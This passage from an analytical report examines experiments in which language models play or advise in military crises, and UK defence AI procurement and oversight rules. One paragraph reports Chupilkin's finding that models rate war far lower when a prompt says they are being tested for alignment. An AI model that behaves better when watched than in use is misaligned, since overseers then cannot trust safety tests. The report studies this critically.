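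It is less certain that the deadline caused the jump, because Payne did not run the same crisis with and without one. The deadline scenarios also tended to be more desperate. In one, Payne told leaders that the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation" and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, Payne told them that defeat would destroy the regime and that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the deadline from the rest of the scenario. The best evidence for a deadline effect comes from a contest over mining rights with a 15-turn limit. National survival was not at stake, but GPT-5.2 still reached 450 in one game and 725 in the other.

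### Why an earlier study found so little escalation

Six months earlier, in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (2025), Payne had reported almost the opposite. The study tested prospect theory, which holds that people take more risk when they feel they are losing than when they feel they are ahead. Five models faced international disputes in which they had three options:

- Negotiate, for a certain gain of 0.5 points.
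- Match the opponent's move, for a 50 per cent chance of 1 point.
- Escalate, for a 25 per cent chance of 2 points.

Each option is worth 0.5 points on average. When the two most military scenarios described a loss instead of a gain, the models moved from negotiating towards matching, as the theory predicts. But across the three English-language scenarios, the models chose to escalate only once in over 700 valid decisions. Payne concluded that earlier warnings about escalation were "overly simplistic".

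A change of models cannot fully explain the difference, because both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4. It escalated at most once in the English scenarios of the 2025 study, but reached the level of a strategic nuclear threat in 64 per cent of its games in the 2026 study.

The rules of the two studies created different incentives. In the earlier study, from 2025, negotiating guaranteed a gain and escalating failed three times out of four, whereas in the later one the more aggressive side usually took territory. The earlier study offered three options, one of them highly aggressive, while the later one offered 30 actions, including 21 escalatory ones, ten of them nuclear. The earlier study also asked for a single decision, so no opponent could answer an escalation with a bigger one. An experimenter could find out which difference mattered most by changing one at a time, for example by rewarding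 negotiation in the longer game.

Users can also change how much a model escalates. Elbaum and Panter ran a version of Rivera's game with one small model, Mistral-7B. Lowering its temperature, which controls how random its output is, from 1 to 0.01 reduced average escalation by 48 per cent. In a separate test, they told the model playing each nation to write de-escalation strategies before acting. That reduced escalation by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear attacks.

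Elbaum and Panter argue that calls to restrict language models in national security are therefore premature. Their result does show that a model's tendency to escalate is not fixed. However, they did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so the calmer decisions were not necessarily better. And if a short instruction can more than halve escalation, a careless one might increase it.

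### Sensitivity to wording and language

Jensen and colleagues tested models as advisers and repeated every question to see how consistent the advice was. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis, and collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. In a crisis, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The two nuclear options made up 8 per cent of ERNIE's answers, the lowest share, and 23 per cent of GLM's, the highest. Almost all of these answers recommended threats, and every model recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers.

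The advice was often unstable. Each model answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of escalation prompts. On 24 per cent of these prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models also recommended nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of answers) than when advising the United States (10 per cent), though some of that gap may reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine. Sentences about a threat to national survival and a possible strategic strike had a smaller effect. They significantly increased the share of nuclear recommendations for three models, by at most 8.3 percentage points. The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, so it cannot show whether experts would have been more restrained or more consistent.

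Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, kept the scenario the same and changed the language of the prompt. Nine models advised a country in the final round of a fictional strategy game. Only their side had nuclear weapons, and launching them guaranteed victory. The table gives the share of runs in which two of the models launched:

| Model and situation | English | Japanese |
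|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, already winning easily | 40% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, sides level | 93% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, losing badly | 97% | 90% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1, already winning easily | 53% | 13% |

Five other models launched in most runs in every language. Switching from English to another language does not always make models more restrained. When Gemini Pro was winning easily, it launched in every French and Portuguese run. In Payne's 2025 study, models chose to escalate 12 times in a French version of one dispute, compared with once across all three English scenarios.

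In a follow-up test, Touchent gave Claude Sonnet an English prompt and told it which language to reason in. The model launched in 93 per cent of runs when reasoning in English and 37 per cent when reasoning in Japanese. It had launched in 40 per cent of runs of the same English scenario without any instruction about reasoning, so telling it to do all its analysis in English more than doubled the rate. The game makes launching the winning move and never mentions civilians, so these rates are a poor guide to what models would recommend in a realistic crisis, and the differences between otherwise identical conditions are more informative.

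Political framing has similar effects. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) had eight models play out a dispute over Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt emphasised possible American coercion. When the prompt instead emphasised international law and Greenland's right to self-determination, escalation returned to near its original level.

Models also answer differently when told they are being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered the average from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's rating fell. The probability of success had the largest effect on 17 models without the sentence, and civilian victims had the largest effect on 12 with it, which suggests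 that the reasons behind the ratings changed too. An armed force that reveals the purpose of its safety test may therefore see more restraint in the test than in use.

Chupilkin's models included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which are newer than the ones in Payne's games. But rating a single decision is much simpler than playing through a long crisis, so the results do not show how these newer models would behave as a deadline approached. None of these experiments covers the models released in autumn 2026.

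### Would models mislead commanders?

Inferring from these games that language models would push commanders towards war requires a standard of comparison to show that the models escalate too much. Lamparth's experts provide one for older models. In the simulations that Solopova and colleagues studied, the students also chose more severe actions in the second round, though their shift was smaller than Gemini's or Claude's. Payne's games had no human players, and people told that hesitation meant annihilation might also have used nuclear weapons.

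The inference also depends on treating playing and advising as the same task. A player tries to win, while an adviser can explain the risks of several options. When researchers asked models for advice, the results depended heavily on the instructions. Models rarely recommended nuclear use in the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues but often did in Touchent's game, where the adviser was told that its leaders expected it to win.

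A military tool would also differ from the general-purpose models used in most of these experiments, because its developers would add instructions, documents and checks. Elbaum and Panter's results suggest that these additions could make it much less likely to escalate. Jensen and colleagues point out that a configured system may behave differently from its base model, and conclude that each system needs its own tests.

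Finally, a commander would have to accept the bad advice, and the West Point cadets more often made the mistake of rejecting good advice. None of the wargame experiments tested how a commander would respond to a model's recommendation.

The evidence more strongly supports the worry that models give unstable advice than the worry that they would push commanders into war, which it does not show. A commander who asks a model once might be advised to make a conventional threat, with no sign that asking again could produce advice to make a nuclear one. Staff could reduce this risk by asking several times in different wordings and showing the commander how much the answers vary.

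### Cheap opponents and new options

Defenders of language models can reply that human wargames have many of the same weaknesses. Solopova and colleagues note that good crisis simulations need expert facilitators and trained participants, which makes them hard to repeat. Human players also know that nobody will die, and human umpires can distort the results. Epstein cites the wargaming specialist Stephen Downes-Martin, who calls the umpire "the dominant player" because the umpire controls the reality everyone else sees. Payne argues that models could play thousands of games, which would be prohibitively expensive with people.

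This is a fair criticism of human wargames, but running more games with a language model has the same limit as running more simulations of a city. A thousand games played by GPT-5.2 show how much its play varies, but a foreign government might behave quite differently.

The case for using models is stronger when they only have to suggest possibilities. A planning team might think of four ways an enemy could respond to a blockade. A model could quickly suggest forty, and the team could discard the foolish ones. An unlikely move can still be worth preparing for. In one of Payne's games, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12 and treated GPT-5.2's restraint as weakness. GPT-5.2 then made a strategic nuclear threat and won. Planners who study that game might look more carefully at what a losing opponent could do at the last moment.

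Models can also leave out important options. Payne's models never made a concession, so a list of enemy moves based on their play could omit a peace offer designed to divide an alliance. By contrast, the models that Solopova and colleagues tested mostly justified their choices in terms of cooperation and stability, with little adversarial reasoning. Planners could get a wider range of ideas by using several models and asking for both conciliatory and hostile moves.

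## Venture-backed suppliers and UK policy on defence AI

Private companies develop most software that a military staff might use for simulation and planning, and many of the younger ones depend on venture capital. Venture funds buy shares in new companies, expecting many to fail and a few to grow fast enough to cover the losses. Improbable raised money this way from SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, in 2017, and one of SoftBank's funds joined a £115 million funding round in April 2022. By December 2022, the company put its total funding at $800 million, according to UKTN's *VR startup Improbable to make job cuts*.

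### Private money, speed and choice

Venture-backed suppliers appeal to a ministry mainly because investors pay for much of the development. Skyral (2025) put past research and development spending at over $100 million. The firm dates its founding to June 2023, so much of that money probably came from Improbable. By comparison, the Ministry of Defence counted a little over £2 million in combined government innovation funding for Skyral and Cervus, another member of the ACTS consortium.

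The ministry also paid Improbable through contracts, mostly at undisclosed prices, so outsiders cannot calculate how much of the cost investors covered. *Improbable to sell off metaverse defence business* (Cooke, 2023) mentions £132.4 million of contracts, but that is the total for the ministry's wider data and technology awards. Investors also expect to recover their money with a profit, partly from later sales to the ministry.

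The second attraction is speed. Edward Stringer, a retired air marshal, told MPs in the Defence Sub-Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK Defence* (2024) that the ministry still bought software as if it were buying ships. Lawyers negotiate thousands of pages of requirements, and a large contractor delivers years later. A software company would rather release a basic version that works, see how people use it and keep improving it. In the International Relations and Defence Committee's *Defence concepts and capabilities* (2022), Oliver Lewis, co-founder of the software start-up Rebellion Defence, called the traditional hardware contractors he was competing with for work "catastrophically bad" at developing software.

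Start-ups also give the ministry more British suppliers to choose from. It has paid at least two to work on large simulations. The Stack's *MOD spends £20 million on synthetic war gaming platform* describes a research and development agreement with Hadean, the firm that helped build the London simulation. Like Improbable, Hadean is a venture-backed firm that started out in the "metaverse", the industry's name for shared virtual worlds. In 2022 it raised $30 million from investors including Epic Games and In-Q-Tel, which invests on behalf of American intelligence agencies. The ministry said it wanted to test what Hadean's platform could do, so the agreement is evidence of its interest but not yet of results. A second supplier is a useful fallback if the ministry can move its models from one platform to the other.

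### When the investors' plans change

In early December 2022, Improbable's American defence business was demonstrating Skyral at a large military training conference. Days later, managers began telling staff that the business was closing. Caitlin Dohrman, who ran it, blamed the parent company's decision to concentrate on its commercial metaverse work and become profitable sooner. She said the closure had nothing to do with the quality of the work, and that the products her team was delivering to government customers "will no longer be available". Breaking Defense's *Military metaverse firm Improbable shuts down US defense arm* (2022) also reports the parent company's reply that the American office was a small part of its defence business and that it would look for further US work through partners.

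British customers fared better. Cooke reports that Improbable made 95 people in its defence team redundant in December 2022 and restructured the business to make it profitable. On 5 June 2023, Improbable announced the sale of the defence business to investors led by NOIA Capital, a Luxembourg firm that manages money for wealthy families (Improbable, 2023). About 70 engineers and modellers would move to the new owners, along with the Ministry of Defence contracts. The sale needed government approval, and the parties did not disclose the price.

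Ebbutt reported that the business was trading as Skyral by December 2023, with Joe Robinson still in charge. By June 2025, when NOIA led a further $20 million investment, two co-founders, Naomi Hulme and Jason Kennedy, were running it.

The company's change of plan ended the product for its American customers and gave its British customers a new supplier. The British outcome supports the argument that useful technology can stay in use after its first investors leave. But it depended on finding a buyer for the business, and the ministry has not published any contract terms that would have protected the ministry if there had been no buyer. Large defence contractors also drop products, but they are less likely to run out of money.

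Lewis put much of the blame for such failures on the ministry, which he told peers was "one of the worst customers in the world", although he thought it more flexible than the Pentagon. British contracts in his field were worth $2 million to $5 million, compared with $50 million to $100 million for similar American ones, so he expected software firms to leave for the United States. He said most defence start-ups either went bankrupt or sold themselves to an established contractor. Simona Soare of Lancaster University similarly warned MPs about AI companies in general, saying that only about one start-up in five or six survived beyond four years.

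Improbable does not fit Lewis's explanation well. Two months after he spoke, it closed its office in the richer market and kept its British one. Slow contracts may have made the defence business less profitable, but the parent company's wish to concentrate on virtual worlds better explains the timing.

Lewis also said investors want a young company to gain users, active contracts and then revenue, all fairly quickly. None of these measures whether a simulation gives the right answer. A company can satisfy its investors by persuading customers to try the product, so it has a reason to promise a lot before it has evidence that the product works. When Improbable sold the defence business, its chief operating officer, Peter Lipka, said it was on the way to becoming one of Britain's first new prime contractors in decades. A prime contractor deals directly with the ministry and manages the other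 suppliers. Three years later, Skyral won its biggest announced military job as one of five companies in a consortium led by Raytheon UK. Skyral also claims to have found ways of reducing child stunting in Indonesia "over 50 times faster" than conventional methods, but that figure doesn't measure whether those ways work.

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, argues in *Britain's plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity of the military* that AI systems built to find targets faster leave people too little time to judge whether an attack is lawful. Commanders may act on a false alarm, and an opponent may retaliate before anyone discovers the mistake. Venture capital could make this worse, since a fund that needs fast growth has little reason to favour a slow trial.

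The ministry replies that humans remain legally responsible for its use of AI, and that AI can make planning more rigorous as well as quicker. This argument is stronger for simulations than for targeting, because staff who run a simulation a week before an operation have time to question it. They would lose that time if commanders came to expect a new plan every hour.

### Three meanings of "sovereign"

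British officials often call a technology "sovereign" to suggest that the country can rely on it. The word can refer to where the supplier develops its software, who controls the intellectual property, or who owns the company. Each of these protects a customer in a different way.

In its announcement of ACTS, the ministry called Skyral's software a "sovereign" capability, developed in the UK, with the intellectual property "firmly under UK control". That covers the first two meanings of the word. On the third, a Luxembourg firm led the group that bought the business in 2023. "UK control" is also ambiguous. If a British-registered company holds the rights, British law applies to them, but the ministry may still be unable to give the code to another supplier. If the ministry holds the rights itself, or has a licence that survives the company's closure, it can keep using the software whatever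 the owners decide.

Raytheon UK, which leads the consortium, employs a British team but belongs to an American group. The ministry said nothing about the intellectual property in Raytheon UK's own contribution. In January 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked what assessment the government had made of security and resilience when giving Army training to an American-owned company. The minister, Lord Coaker, replied that all bidders had undergone security assessments and that the Army would remain responsible for delivering training. In his answer, printed in Parallel Parliament's *Army* (2026), he did not discuss ownership or explain what would happen if the parent company changed its priorities.

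The closure of Improbable's American office shows why ownership matters even between close allies. Improbable was a foreign supplier to the Pentagon, and the decision that ended its product came from London. Tinline (2026), in *UK's armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch*, says that Britain likewise gives up some sovereignty when it buys the most advanced American systems. He thinks it can develop its own AI without abandoning the alliance. For a simulation, the cheapest safeguard is probably a contract that gives the ministry the code, the data and the right to pass both to someone else.

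### The rules for a simulation that informs a decision

The ministry has no single rule on using simulated civilians to choose between military plans. An Army headquarters that wanted to use them to choose between two plans for clearing a market district would have to combine general principles on AI with separate policies on AI and on simulation.

The principles date from June 2022, when the ministry published its overall plan for adopting the technology, the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022), alongside a policy on responsible use. A government technology-ethics unit helped to write them, according to RTAU's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022). Applied to the market, the five principles mean roughly the following:

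- **Human-centricity:** staff consider how the tool could affect people, including residents of the real district.
- **Responsibility:** particular people answer for the tool and for what happens when someone uses it.
- **Understanding:** those who rely on the results know what the simulation can and cannot show.
- **Bias and harm mitigation:** the team looks for errors that could hurt some groups more than others, such as simulated families that escape faster than real ones would.
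- **Reliability:** the team demonstrates that the tool works dependably and securely.

The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, turns these principles into instructions. (A JSP, or Joint Service Publication, is a rulebook for the whole of defence.) JSP 936 covers AI that helps staff develop courses of action. It may also cover a simulated crowd, depending on how the crowd works. The ministry defines AI broadly, as machines doing tasks that normally need human intelligence, and leaves staff to judge mixed cases. A simulated crowd trained on data would clearly count as AI, but one that follows a few handwritten rules might not.

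If the policy applies, the team must define the conditions in which the tool is meant to work, set performance targets and show that the tool meets them. It must also test what happens outside those conditions. The more harm a failure could cause, the stronger the evidence must be. If the team cannot reduce the uncertainty to a tolerable level, it must not use AI.

Some of the most relevant safeguards are only recommendations. Teams "should" give users a measure of the uncertainty in the results, identify other sources of the same information, and have an expert check the output when it supports an important or risky decision. Participants in Holbrook's drone experiment often reversed their judgement after receiving random advice, so there is a good case for making the expert check compulsory whenever lives depend on the plan.

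Who approves the tool depends on its ethical risk, which combines how bad the harm could be with how likely it is:

| Risk remaining after safeguards | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The ministry's second permanent under-secretary, or exceptionally a minister |
| Major | A senior body covering all of defence, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The part of defence running the project, such as the Army, which can delegate the decision |

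The rating assumes that the safeguards work. If the team believes that an expert will catch the simulation's mistakes, it can rate the remaining risk as moderate and keep the decision within the Army. A team that is optimistic about the safeguards can therefore have them checked by someone of lower rank. Each major part of defence must also send the second permanent under-secretary an annual statement on the ethics of its AI, backed by evidence that auditors can examine.

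JSP 936 holds AI from outside suppliers to the same standard as AI made within the ministry. Suppliers must demonstrate their competence and justify their confidence in any third-party software they build on, which could be demanding for a start-up that uses another company's language model. The policy also recommends, but does not require, that contracts settle who owns the data, algorithms, models and tests, and that teams check whether another country's export controls could stop the ministry from changing or using the system. Both questions are worth asking about Skyral and Raytheon UK.

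Under the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Policy for Modelling & Simulation (M&S)* (2023), or JSP 939, every simulation project counts as non-compliant until a specialist has assessed it against eight principles and the head of the ministry's technical authority for simulation has endorsed it. The principles cover matters such as reusing existing models, choosing approved standards, keeping documentation and taking terrain data from the proper source. None covers whether simulated people behave like real ones, so a simulation could pass even if it showed a crowd moving in the wrong direction. When the ministry uses a simulation for formal analysis, the Treasury's guide to good analysis, the *Aqua Book*, takes precedence over JSP 939.

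JSP 939 offers some protection against dependence on one company. It calls proprietary standards "a liability" and prefers open ones, which would make it easier to move models between Skyral's platform and a rival's.

In December 2023 the Army had no dedicated specialist to make these assessments. Two officers responsible for training capability made them in addition to their main jobs, even though the policy called for assessors to be independent of the areas buying the simulations. The Collective Training Transformation Programme, which later bought ACTS, was to provide extra help. The Army may have fixed this since. The official page for the Ministry of Defence's *Defence policy for modelling and simulation (JSP 939)* (2018) records a January 2025 update that lengthened the accompanying guidance from 35 pages to 47.

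The ministry publishes the main rules but not the details that would show how strictly it applies them. The second part of JSP 936, which contains the method for rating ethical risk, is not public. Assessments under JSP 939 go into a store that only people in defence can consult. Some secrecy is reasonable, since an enemy could learn from a test report where a planning tool fails, but this argument is weaker for the general method of rating risk.

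### Strategy and spending since 2025

The 2025 Strategic Defence Review found serious weaknesses in the armed forces' readiness, stockpiles and procurement. According to the House of Lords Library, it called for much wider use of AI and drones. The review also warned, Schwarz notes, that technology was outpacing regulation and that Britain's competitors were unlikely to follow common ethical standards. She accepts that this may be true but does not think it justifies lower standards in Britain.

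Ministers carried the review forward on 10 June 2026, when John Healey, then Defence Secretary, and his senior colleagues signed the Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026). They promised a new approach to AI and a legal and ethical framework for it. They also said they would look for ways to buy from several suppliers without becoming locked in to one, and would explore quick tests of any AI model with the government's AI Security Institute. Healey resigned over defence funding the next day, according to AFP's *Dan Jarvis named new UK defence minister* (2026).

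Jarvis published the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Investment Plan* (2026) on 30 June. It gives £100 million over four years to Taskforce RAID, a team that will try to automate military planning among other jobs, and £80 million to AI to help Army commanders make faster, better decisions. Under the plan, a "common synthetic environment" will support the network linking sensors to weapons. This environment sounds much like what Improbable proposed in 2020. The plan gives it no separate budget and sets no test for it, but the ministry promises new policy frameworks on dependable AI and its responsible use. Until those frameworks replace JSP 936, its approval rules still apply.

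Thomas (2026), in *UK Government makes history with new Defence Secretary*, reported that by 21 July the country had another Prime Minister and Defence Secretary. The policy direction stayed the same. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, observed in October that the new government had "doubled down" on military AI. In December the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) named the first two winners of a scheme to support British AI companies. Such schemes may help more start-ups survive, but they don't show that the resulting products work.

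Campaigners think oversight has fallen behind. Overton (2026), in *Britain's military AI revolution*, written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, criticises official secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards. The ministry can point to its Responsible AI Senior Officers. UK Defence Journal's *MoD publishes report on responsible military AI* says that every major organisation in the ministry now has one. These appointments answer the complaint that nobody is in charge, but they do not show Parliament whether a particular simulation passed its tests, or what the tests were.

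Errors can also enter when people write documents from a simulation's results. Thomas (2026) reports in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* that a freedom of information request showed the ministry does not centrally track this use and leaves individual staff to verify what the AI produces. JSP 936 excludes ordinary office tools when the risk from their output is low. An analyst might correctly report that plan A for the market is better only if few civilians run towards danger. If an official then asks a chatbot to shorten the report and it drops that condition, the minister will read only that plan A is better.
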